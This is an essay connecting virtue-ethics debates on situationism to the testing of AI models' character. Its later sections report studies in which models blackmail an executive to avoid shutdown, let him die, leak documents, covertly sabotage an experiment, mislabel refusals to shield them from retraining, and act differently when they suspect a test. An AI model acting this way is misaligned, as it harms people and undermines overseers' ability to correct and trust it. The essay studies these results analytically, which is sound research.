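Rachana Kamtekar argues in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that the experiments are a poor test of character, because they look for isolated dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, such as helping whenever somebody needs help. Virtue ethics is about a person's character as a whole, including their desires, beliefs and goals, and how they reason from them. As Upton summarises the argument, someone who helped at every opportunity would have to give up all their own projects, and might even abandon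 one needy person as soon as another appeared. A compassionate person therefore sometimes doesn't help, and an observer who records only the act cannot tell whether the reason was good judgement or indifference.

Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, makes the related criticism that experimenters ignore how their subjects understand the situation. A child in Hartshorne and May's study who pocketed loose change may not have thought of it as stealing. A child who lied to protect a classmate may have believed that loyalty mattered more than telling the truth. Sreenivasan also thinks some of the tests involved behaviour only marginally relevant to the trait, since taking a stray coin is very different from fraud.

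Doris replies first that behaviour also matters in judging character. Nobody would want an epitaph that praised their ethical perceptions but admitted that they behaved no better than average. He also argues that moral perception itself varies with the situation. Some of Darley and Batson's hurried students said they had not realised that the man in the doorway might need help. If being late can stop a person from noticing someone in distress, then sensitivity to reasons is no more robust than helpful behaviour.

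The second answer works for students who failed to notice, but not for those who noticed and felt torn because somebody was waiting for them. They were weighing one obligation against another, as Kamtekar expects a reasonable person to do. But her reply would let a defender of traits excuse any failure by saying that the subject saw the situation differently. To prevent this, researchers need to find out how people understand a situation before looking at their behaviour, as the summer-camp researchers did by interviewing children and staff. Doris prefers to test people only in conditions that everybody agrees are relevant to the trait.

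Kamtekar also suggests that the trait of obedience may have overridden the trait of compassion in Milgram's laboratory. Alfano replies that obedience fell as the learner came closer, and disappeared when the experimenter demanded to receive the shocks himself. A general trait of obedience cannot explain these changes. A conflict between two motives might, since suffering is harder to ignore in the same room, and an experimenter who asks to be shocked seems less like an authority.

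Even if everyone agreed to judge people by their responses to reasons, they would still have to decide which situations to compare. Sreenivasan argued in 2008 that a virtuous person needs to be consistent across situations that call for the virtue in different ways, such as different dangers. Alfano responds with two invented characters. Romo will rescue a stranger from a train, a charging bull or a man with a knife, but only when he is in a good mood. Schlomo will rescue a stranger from any of the three, but only when he is not in a good mood. Alfano objects that if a test changes the danger but not the mood, Romo looks courageous when he is in a good mood and Schlomo looks courageous when he isn't, even though they never behave alike. He concludes that a test for courage has to vary both the dangers and the details that should make no difference, such as mood.

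### What a single act can show

Sreenivasan argued in 2008 that experiments like Milgram's, which test each person only once, cannot show that anyone lacks a trait, because finding inconsistency requires observing the same person in several situations.

Alfano thinks some virtues require more consistency than others. He calls honesty, fidelity and justice high-fidelity virtues because they require almost perfect consistency. Someone who resists 80% of their opportunities to cheat on a spouse is not faithful. One lapse is therefore stronger evidence against having such a virtue than one success is for having it, just as landing tails once rules out a two-headed coin but landing heads once doesn't confirm one. Generosity, tact and diligence are low-fidelity virtues, and someone who gives to charity on one occasion in five may still count as charitable.

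A single lapse can be much stronger evidence against honesty than against generosity. Suppose that one person in ten is honest, that honest people cheat at 1% of their opportunities, and that everyone else cheats at 50%. If we see a stranger resist one temptation, the probability that they are honest rises from 10% to about 18%. If we instead see them cheat once, it falls from 10% to about 0.2%. Now suppose that one person in ten is generous, and that generous people give on 40% of occasions and others on 20%. One refusal to give lowers the probability that someone is generous from 10% to about 8%.

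This distinction also limits what aggregation can show about character. Averaging over many occasions turns a weak tendency to persevere into a good predictor of success, but it does not make a person with a weak tendency towards honesty honest. Alfano cites research linking "grit" to school grades and to staying at West Point. For honesty, he gives the example of a biologist whose eight counts of scientific misconduct in a decades-long career may be enough to disqualify him as an honest scientist.

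Alfano concludes that many of the experiments count against virtue, but his distinction between high-fidelity and low-fidelity virtues helps the situationists less than he suggests. Stopping for a stranger or picking up papers belongs with the low-fidelity virtues, which don't require a person to help every time, so a single failure in Darley and Batson's alley or Isen and Levin's shopping mall is weak evidence about anyone's compassion. A failure in Milgram's experiment is stronger evidence, because a kind person may pass many beggars but should not give electric shocks to a man who is pleading to be released.

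Experiments that test each person once can also put an upper limit on how common a global trait is. If the groups given each version are alike, the share of people who would do the right thing in every version cannot exceed the share who do it in the worst version. In the version where somebody else pressed the switch, only 3 of Milgram's 40 participants refused to go on to the end. Allowing for chance, perhaps one person in ten would have refused in all his versions. This is consistent with the Aristotelian view that virtuous people are rare, but it rules out the assumption that most people would have stopped in every version.

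The premise that morally unimportant details change behaviour is less well supported. Alfano stresses that this premise makes the situationist challenge new, since everybody already knew that people give in to temptation, and a pleasant smell or a good mood is not a temptation. The best-known evidence for it is the dime experiment, which opens Doris's 1998 paper, but later attempts to repeat the experiment failed. The influence of authority and of passive bystanders is much better established, but it is also easier for Aristotelians to accept. People can mistake an expert's insistence or a stranger's calm for a reason, and Aristotelians have always known that people misjudge reasons under pressure.

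### Traits that are neither virtues nor vices

Miller rejects the argument's step from the absence of virtues to the absence of global traits. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* counts his theory of mixed traits, which are neither virtues nor vices, among the views that accept that global traits are widespread. Upton describes an early version of the theory, in which Miller used research on mood to argue that many people have "global helping traits". These traits support predictions about helping in many kinds of situation, but they depend on the person's mood, which compassion should not do.

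Miller can therefore accept most of the experimental results and still hold that people have broad, stable dispositions. But if most people's traits are mixed, everyday descriptions such as "honest" and "cruel" are usually wrong, which is close to what the situationists said. Miller and Doris disagree partly about how to judge a disposition's breadth, because a disposition to help when in a good mood covers many situations but only some moods. Peter Vranas argues from the same experiments that most people are neither good nor bad nor in between, because they would behave admirably in many situations and deplorably in many others.

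### Virtue that depends on other people

In 2000, Maria Merritt questioned a different assumption, that virtue must be self-sufficient. If behaviour varies with the situation, people can sustain good behaviour by keeping the right company. She advised people to choose their social settings carefully, since anyone who tried to make their character independent of those around them would have to withdraw from much of what makes life worthwhile. Harman recommended putting less effort into building character and more into arranging institutions to keep people out of situations where they will act badly.

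Alfano considers Merritt's proposal incomplete, because behaviour depends on moods and noise as well as on company. He suggests that people should also design situations. In one experiment he cites, researchers hung a picture above the honesty box in an academic tearoom and changed it every week. People paid 2.76 times as much per drink in weeks with a picture of eyes as in weeks with a picture of flowers. This result deserves the same caution as the dime study, because a small cue produced a large effect in a single tearoom. In a 2013 book, Alfano adds that calling people virtuous can help make them so, because children who are told they are hard-working become more studious.

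A virtue that depends on support from other people is easier to acquire and easier to lose. Alfano and Montmarquet contrast it with a robust virtue that belongs to the individual alone, which is rare and perhaps unattainable. Montmarquet doubts that the more fragile kind fits our idea of moral responsibility. Harman's example shows the difficulty. Suppose the English of the 1930s would have tolerated the persecution of the Jews if they had lived in Germany. Many people would then say they were luckier than the Germans who did tolerate it, but if character is only how people behave in their actual surroundings, the English were better people.

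### Training a model to have good character

Some AI developers now hope to instill good character in a model through training, as Aristotle thought a good upbringing could in a person. Anthropic, for example, has published a constitution that describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. Doris's question about people also applies to these models. Training might produce global honesty, or only a large collection of local habits that resemble honesty in the situations the developers thought of.

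The reply that virtue is rare does not help an AI developer. A few good people are enough to show that a human ideal is possible, but a developer is responsible for one particular model, and every copy of it has the same weights. The number of copies also raises the standard for high-fidelity virtues. A person who lied once in 10,000 opportunities would be remarkably honest, but a model that lied at the same rate would tell about a hundred lies in a million conversations with one opportunity each.

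In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Andrew Shaw and colleagues test models with irrelevant passages and apply the rarity reply to training data. They suggest that stories of people behaving well in bad conditions may be uncommon in training text, and that stories often use a bad experience to excuse bad behaviour. If so, training a model to produce probable text would work against training it to behave well. They did not test this explanation. Even if it is right, virtue need not be as rare in models as it is in people, because developers choose the training data and can add the missing examples.

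Sreenivasan's objection to one-off experiments mostly disappears, because testers can put the same model through as many situations as they like. Romo and Schlomo suggest how to choose those situations. A tester who wants to know whether a model is honest should vary what it could gain by lying, and also vary things that should make no difference, such as the user's mood. Within each dilemma, the research on distractors varied only things that should make no difference.

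The objection about how subjects understand the situation is at least as serious for models, since Qwen sometimes predicted what a person in a bad mood would do instead of deciding what was right. A model's written reasoning can reveal how it understood the situation, whereas Milgram had no comparable record of his participants' reasoning as they decided. But Alfano warns against trusting the reasons people give. In research by Jonathan Haidt, people condemned incest between siblings in a story, citing the danger of inbreeding. They kept to their verdict even when the experimenter pointed out that the couple had used a condom. Testers can similarly remove the reason a model gave and see whether its answer changes.

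Merritt's idea of socially supported virtue carries over best to AI models, and Shaw and colleagues recommend something like it. Situationists advise recovering alcoholics to avoid bars, and designers could similarly keep models out of contexts that tend to corrupt their judgement. They could separate fact-gathering from decision-making, cut prompts down to the core facts, and take particular care with uses such as mental-health counselling, where users are likely to express negative feelings. Shaw and colleagues would also hold designers, developers and users responsible for what happens. They caution that their findings do not show that models are moral agents or have character traits as humans do.

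A deployer has more control over a model's surroundings than most people have over their own. It can start every session with the same system prompt, whereas a person cannot bring supportive friends to every meeting. But a counselling service cannot remove the distress from what its clients write, and separating the core facts of a case from the rest already takes moral judgement. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help either. Doris's tempted spouse can avoid temptation by declining the dinner invitation, but an agent working in a company's files may come across evidence of fraud that no designer planned for. To find out what it would do, developers have to build such situations and observe its behaviour.

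## What one constructed scenario shows about an AI model

The best-known situation of this kind is a blackmail scenario from Anthropic's June 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". The study covered 16 models, all since succeeded by newer ones, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and, in most versions, that he was about to have Alex shut down. Anthropic wanted to know whether the models would use the affair to stop him.

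The researchers varied two possible motives. To create a threat, they included emails announcing that a new model would replace Alex later that day. To create a conflict of goals, they gave Alex an aim in the system prompt, usually to serve American interests, and included emails showing the company moving towards a more global outlook. In versions without a threat, they stated plainly that Alex would stay. In versions without a conflict, they gave Alex no aim and described the new model as a better performer with the same priorities. The table shows how often some of the models used blackmail in 100 runs of each version.

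| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% |

When the scenario contained neither a threat to the model nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic concluded that these two factors caused the blackmail, and the design supports this because the researchers varied them. The content of the goal also mattered. In a second scenario, where the model could leak confidential documents to a rival company, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4 with eight goals. It leaked the documents in 84% of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy, but in only 2% when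 its goal was to put ethical principles first.

Anthropic disclosed how much the design limited the models' options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, and that the chief executive and the board were out of reach. The researchers rewrote the prompts repeatedly to make two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. They acknowledged forcing models "into binary choices between failure and harm", and that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have suggested that Alex was meant to connect them. When ethical options were available, the models generally preferred them.

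Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate therefore comes from a situation that researchers had adjusted until the model behaved badly, much as Milgram seems to have adjusted his procedure until most people obeyed. It is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail people at work, and Anthropic said that nothing in the research suggested models do so spontaneously.

In these results, whether the model or the situation appears to matter more depends on which versions of the blackmail scenario are included. Across all three versions, the version accounts for about 30% of the variance in whether a run ended in blackmail, and differences between models account for about 19%. Without the version that had neither motive, the figures are about 8% for the version and 37% for the models. Both calculations use the same models and differ only in the range of situations, so neither pair of figures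 measures the power of situations in general.

### How observers infer traits

The blackmail first became widely known through the report Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4. The report said that earlier Claude models had also resorted to blackmail, though less often. It gave no results for other developers' models, so readers could not tell whether they would have done the same, and might naturally have concluded that Claude was unusually ruthless.

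In 1967 the social psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris studied this kind of inference by asking students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's rule in Cuba, supposedly by another student, and to estimate the writer's real opinion. The estimates for the two kinds of essay differed by about 42 points on a scale from 10 to 70 when readers believed the writer had chosen which side to argue, and by about 21 points when they believed an instructor had assigned it. Readers allowed for the assignment but still treated the essay as a sign of what its writer believed. In 1977 Lee Ross named this tendency the fundamental attribution error.

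Similarly, someone who reads a blackmail transcript may know that researchers wrote the emails and blocked the alternatives, and still attribute the blackmail mainly to the model's character. It is hard to judge from one transcript how much to allow for the scenario, whereas Jones and Harris could compare chosen essays with assigned ones.

Harold Kelley, also in 1967, proposed that people can identify the cause of someone's behaviour by asking three questions. Suppose a diner sends back the soup. Consensus is whether other diners send it back too. Distinctiveness is whether this diner complains only about this soup or about food everywhere. Consistency is whether the diner sends it back on every visit. If everyone returns the soup and this diner rarely complains elsewhere, the soup is probably bad. If nobody else returns it and this diner complains in every restaurant, the cause is probably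 the diner. If the diner sent it back on only one visit, the cause may be something about that evening. Kelley compared this reasoning to the analysis of variance, a statistical method that splits differences in behaviour by their source.

Consensus was high when the June 2025 study extended the comparison to other developers' models. With both motives present, 15 of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle at least once, and 12 did so in more than half of their runs. Distinctiveness was also high, because the blackmail disappeared when the motives were removed. By Kelley's rule, the situation is the main explanation, so readers who had concluded that Claude was unusually ruthless were mostly wrong.

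But the rule leads to a different conclusion for the version with the threat alone. Only six of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle in more than half of their runs of that version, and four never did. Claude Opus 4's 86% rate there is therefore better evidence of something particular to that model than its 96% rate in the version where most models did the same.

Refraining from blackmail can be informative for the same reason. When most models resort to it, those that mostly don't, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are unusual. They may have had a stronger tendency to behave well, or they may just have failed to infer that the affair could help them. Llama's blackmail rate also rose from 0% to 12% after a small addition to the prompt.

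### A model that behaved differently from the rest

A follow-up a year later produced a result with much less consensus. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models misbehaving in several simulated jobs. In one, the model is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It has objected that a planned experiment would take away another model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader has overruled it and restricted where it can post, and the experiment is about to start.

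The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. An auditing model improvised the colleagues' parts, so the runs differed somewhat. GPT-5.5 classified the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs while presenting the work as legitimate. Kimi K2.6 did something similar once. The other ten models never acted covertly in their 200 runs.

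Open interference was much more common. Each of the 12 models blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team about it in at least two runs, for a total of 88 of 240 runs. Under Kelley's rule, the widespread open interference suggests that the situation strongly encourages a model to step in, while the concealment points to Gemini 3.1 Pro itself as the cause. Counting every unauthorised action as "sabotage" would have hidden this difference.

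Gemini's behaviour was also fairly low in distinctiveness. Lynch and colleagues found that it concealed unauthorised actions in other simulated jobs, including one in cybersecurity. Its consistency is harder to describe, because it interfered in 19 of 20 runs but hid what it had done about half the time.

Comparisons between the models require caution for two reasons. A model that never acted covertly in its 20 runs might still do so up to about 16% of the time. More importantly, Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for misbehaviour and revising the setup against particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version of the scenario most likely to make that model misbehave.

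Suppose two models each misbehave in one of 50 versions of a scenario, but not in the same one. A tester who rewrites the scenario until the first model misbehaves, and then runs both models on that version, will see frequent misbehaviour from the first and none from the second. Consensus will look low even though the models are equally prone to misbehave. This kind of search probably exaggerated the contrast between Gemini and the others, but it may not explain all of it, because the researchers also tested revisions of the scenario on Claude Opus 4.5, which never acted covertly in the final runs.

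GPT-5.5 was less consistent in another scenario, where a company founder wants help hiding a payment to himself from investors. It helped him in some runs, refused in others, and in others warned the investors without telling him. Someone who read only one of these transcripts could have concluded that GPT-5.5 was corrupt, properly cautious or a vigilante. Each description fits some of the runs, but none predicts what the model would do in the next one.

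The best-controlled experiment in the follow-up tested models that grade other models' behaviour. The researchers took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked various models to label whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant". One version of the prompt included a sentence saying that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the sentence instead said that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used this way, Opus gave the wrong label in 3.3% of cases.

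Because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, the experiment shows what the model was responding to, which a single transcript could not have done. The result looks like one of Mischel and Shoda's if–then profiles, in which Claude Opus 4.8 mislabels a refusal if the correct label would help train refusals away. Models from four other developers gave the wrong label in only 1% to 14% of cases under the first version of the sentence. But the tendency may not be a trait specific to Claude models, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Different transcripts might have revealed a similar tendency in other developers' models.

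### When every model does the same

Kelley's rule compares individuals, so it cannot detect a tendency they all share. Nearly everyone pulls a hand away from a hot stove. Because consensus is almost complete, the rule correctly identifies the stove as the cause when one person pulls away. But this reflex is also a fact about human bodies. Milgram's result is a fact about people in the same sense, even if we learn little from it about how the participants differed.

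So even when the rule attributes the blackmail to the situation, we may still have learned something about the models. Anthropic interpreted the agreement between models in the opposite way to a situationist. It argued that the behaviour might have been an aberration if only one model had blackmailed Kyle, but that finding it in models from many developers suggested a more systematic risk.

The two interpretations are compatible because they answer different questions. A scenario in which nearly all models misbehave is little help to a company choosing between suppliers, because it shows little about how the models differ. It is more useful to a company deciding whether to let any model handle its email unsupervised, since misbehavior is no less of a risk when competitors' models share it.

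Adding more models or more runs of the same scenario does not separate a general tendency from the effect of the scenario. Testing the models in other situations would help, and so would comparing them with something other than a language model. Suppose researchers gave the same emails to human office workers and told them they were about to lose their jobs. If most of them also resorted to blackmail, we would attribute the behavior more to the situation. If hardly any did, the results would suggest that models have a general tendency that people do not share.

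Agreement among 16 models is also weaker evidence than agreement among 16 strangers. Seven of the 16 were versions of Claude, and different developers train their models on much of the same text. If that text contains many stories in which a character discovers an affair and uses it as leverage, the models may agree because they learned the same plot. The models would still have this tendency, but a developer might be able to change it through training. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests.

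### The comparison with ape language

The most detailed objection to inferring traits from such scenarios is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The paper compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

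Summerfield and colleagues see a similar danger in tests of language models. A model responds only when prompted, so the researcher always supplies part of the cause of its behaviour. They argue that the blackmail scenario shows that models can behave this way but not much about how prone they are to do so, because it ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They also think that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody would be alarmed. A model that wavers between finishing a task and allowing itself to be shut down may be doing much the same thing.

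Some of their general criticisms do not apply to the blackmail study, which counted outcomes over many runs and included a version without either motive. But that version only shows that the motives mattered. To find out how much the lack of alternatives mattered, the researchers would have needed another version that kept the threat but let Alex reach the chief executive.

Summerfield and colleagues also suggest that what researchers call scheming may be ordinary instruction-following. This explains some models much better than others. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when the system prompt gave it a goal to defend and in none when it did not, as we would expect if it was taking an instruction too far. Without a goal in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him in 86% of runs. With both motives present, a direct instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage only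 reduced its rate from 96% to 37%. Anthropic could not tell how much of the remaining behaviour came from a drive for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the setup.

Summerfield and colleagues also question Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They doubt that such words suit a system that can play many roles, and compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. Nobody concludes from the performance that the actor is violent offstage.

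This is a good objection to claims about what a model wants or believes. It is weaker against the claim that a model has a trait, because a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way need not involve any wish or belief. The comparison with acting also assumes that the performance ends. A company that deploys an agent gives it a role in the system prompt, as Anthropic did with Alex, but that agent's emails reach real people.

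Anthropic knew of no such misbehaviour in real use when it published the 2025 study. Lynch and colleagues cite a later case in which a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One incident is not enough to tell how often agents do this, but it shows that coercive behaviour also happens outside fictional companies.

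### Whether the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Milgram's experiments had a similar problem, since some participants doubted that the shocks were real, but a tester can ask a model whether it thinks it is being tested before it acts.

Anthropic added an instruction to the blackmail scenario for Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model wrote that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time. In the rest, it did not commit to either. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

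Because of this large difference, Anthropic suggested that its tests might underestimate how often models would misbehave in realistic conditions. That may be right, but the comparison is only a correlation. The researchers did not control which belief Claude held in each run, so the runs may also have differed in some other way that affected both its verdict and its behaviour. As Anthropic acknowledged, a model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its answer.

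The notice itself seems to have had a strong effect. Even if Claude had blackmailed in every run where it did not say whether it was being tested, its overall rate would have been about 30%, far below the 86% and 96% it reached without the notice. Raising the possibility of a test may therefore have changed its behaviour, whatever it concluded.

A later experiment provides better causal evidence. Anthropic researchers suppressed internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reran the original blackmail scenario. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The original 0% therefore depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested. A low rate in a famous scenario should be interpreted as carefully as a high one, because the model may have become better at recognising the scenario without changing how it would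 act elsewhere.

The effect does not always go in this direction. In the simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to be meaningful. If Gemini behaved well only when it thought it was being watched, we would expect it to have acted covertly less often when it suspected a test. It may instead have treated a suspected test as a story in which an agent is supposed to rebel.

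A model's behaviour in a safety test may depend more on what it thinks the test measures than on whether it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use. The models had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look less safe than it is.

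Some newer models do behave differently when told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often two Claude models cheated on a task that offered them an obvious shortcut. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by Fable 5.1, the previous version, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But only the line changed, so this is more direct evidence than sorting runs by what the model wrote.

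Recognition of evaluations is also becoming more common. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra in the new model's system card, the report a developer publishes on its tests of a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the earlier model was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without writing anything about them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

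In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

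Summerfield and colleagues argued in 2025 that the evidence for evaluation awareness was weak. In the study they criticised, models had only distinguished test transcripts from ordinary conversations when asked. The critics compared this to software that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without having any information about where its own computer is. The newer evidence is harder to dismiss this way, because models now raise the possibility that they are being tested themselves, and at least one changes its behaviour when told that it is. A model could do all of this without an inner experience of being watched.

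Anthropic compared runs of Claude Opus 4 that mentioned a possible test with runs that did not. Such a comparison is no longer informative when 96% of runs mention a test, because so few others are left. Lynch and colleagues excluded every transcript that mentioned a test when choosing their main examples, but this does not exclude runs in which the model recognised the test without writing about it. A more realistic scenario may help for a while. Hsu and Arnesen instead compare tests with decisions that models make in real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two.

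## The same models compared across scenarios and ordinary tasks

Hartshorne and May gave the same children several tests, which let them ask whether honesty was one trait or many. In 2026, a small independent study costing about $440 took a similar approach with language models. The researchers ran Anthropic's published blackmail scenario on 22 models from nine developers, and tested ten of those models on two more scenarios from the same set. In the leak scenario, a model can pass on its company's confidential documents. In the rescue scenario, the executive who ordered the model's shutdown is trapped in an overheating server room, and the model can cancel the emergency call that would save him. The researchers ran each version 100 times and had GPT-4o judge whether the model had taken the harmful action.

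| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Let the executive die |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 85% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | about 0% each | about 0% each |

The researchers concluded that testing a model in one scenario reveals almost nothing about its behaviour in others. They did not report a correlation, but the rates in the table give a Pearson correlation of about 0.77 between the two scenarios, far above Mischel's ceiling of 0.30. Without the three models near zero, the correlation is about 0.63. Among the other seven, 16 of the 21 possible pairs of models keep the same order in both scenarios.

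The figure is so high partly because each rate averages 100 runs, whereas Hartshorne and May's 0.23 is the correlation between one test and another. The correlation between a single run in the blackmail scenario and a single run of the same model in the rescue scenario would be about 0.57, or 0.40 without the three models near zero. Both are still well above what Hartshorne and May found in children.

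The researchers' warning is much better supported if it concerns each model's rate rather than the models' ranking. The average rate is almost identical in the two scenarios, but Gemma's rises by 57 percentage points from blackmail to letting someone die, and Kimi's falls by 67. The blackmail results would have been a fair guide to how the whole group ranked in the other scenario, but a company that had tested only for blackmail would have wrongly considered Gemma far safer than Kimi.

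Ten models is also a very small sample. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 0.77 among ten models is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.28 to 0.94, and with only seven models the range includes zero. Leaving out Kimi raises the observed correlation to 0.90. Two of the ten models come from DeepSeek and two from OpenAI, so the cases are not all independent. Mixing small, old models with large, new ones also produces higher correlations than a more uniform group would, as in the comparison of models in Milgram's experiment.

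The blackmail and letting-die scenarios are also closely related, since in both a model harms the executive who is about to shut it down. In the leak scenario, Qwen leaked documents in 49% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 54%, Gemma in 78%, Gemini in 97%, and Ministral and DeepSeek V3.2 in 98%. Across these six models, blackmail and letting the executive die correlate at 0.84, but leaking correlates at only about 0.26 with blackmail and 0.23 with letting him die. Correlations across six models are imprecise, but these suggest that a willingness to harm the executive may be narrower than a willingness to misbehave.

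Qwen's 49% also affects how its 0% for blackmail should be interpreted. The researchers had first attributed the 0% to a lack of ability, because the model could not carry out the scheme coherently. A small model may be able to forward a file but fail to see that an affair gives it leverage. Good behaviour in a demanding scenario is therefore weak evidence of a good disposition unless the tester also knows that the model could have misbehaved.

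### What one added instruction changes

The study also tested versions of the system prompt that told models not to endanger people, that a compliance team would review their actions, that nobody would review them, or that they could use whatever strategy worked. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 91% of runs and DeepSeek Chat, an older DeepSeek model, did so in 72%. With the instruction not to endanger people, the rates were 9% for GPT-4.1 and 74% for DeepSeek Chat. Which of two models behaves worse in the same scenario can therefore depend on one line of the prompt.

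DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to the safety instruction much more in some scenarios than in others. Its rate of letting the executive die fell from 91% to between 10% and 13%, and its rate of leaking fell from 54% to 12%, but it still used blackmail in 64% of runs. An if–then profile describes this model better than a general label such as "obeys safety instructions" or "ignores safety instructions". More scenarios would be needed to show whether the pattern depends on the type of harm or on some detail of the emails.

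GPT-4.1 blackmailed 24 percentage points more often when the prompt said that nobody would see its actions than when it mentioned the compliance team. The researchers interpret this as strategic, meaning that the model behaves better when it expects to be caught. They also acknowledge a simpler possibility, that the mention of a compliance team may cue a model to follow the rules. People respond to such cues too. A driver who slows down near a police car may be afraid of a fine or may just have been reminded of the speed limit.

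The most consistent models were those that hardly ever misbehaved. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had misbehaviour rates of 0% or 1% in all three scenarios under every instruction the researchers tried, including broad permission. This consistency covers only one family of well-known scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test, and Anthropic had by then reported progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original versions. But in the follow-up by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped a company founder hide a payment from investors.

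A separate 2026 test of 17 models shows how much such low rates can change with the prompt. In each of its 100 scenarios, the record already contained three unsafe actions before the model chose its next action. With a neutral system prompt, the developers' best-aligned leading models chose an unsafe action at most 4% of the time. Adding a sentence that told them to stay consistent with the earlier actions raised this rate to between 91% and 98%. The neutral-prompt results alone would have suggested that these models had a robust trait.

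### Traits in routine work

Most of what agents do is unlike the trapped-executive scenario. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for traits in records of agents doing set tasks, such as repairing software, answering research questions and handling customer-service conversations. They collected 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks. After discarding unusable records, they took at most 30 runs from each combination of model, kind of task and harness to keep popular benchmarks from dominating the sample. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses.

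Each run was described by 318 features, of which 211 concern what the agent does and 107 concern how it writes. For the first group, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read every step and attached labels such as "planning", "reasoning" or "executing" to short quotations from it. A feature might be the share of labels that are planning, or how often a step with planning follows one in which the agent evaluated its results. The writing features come from a program that measures things such as the share of pronouns, negations or words of certainty.

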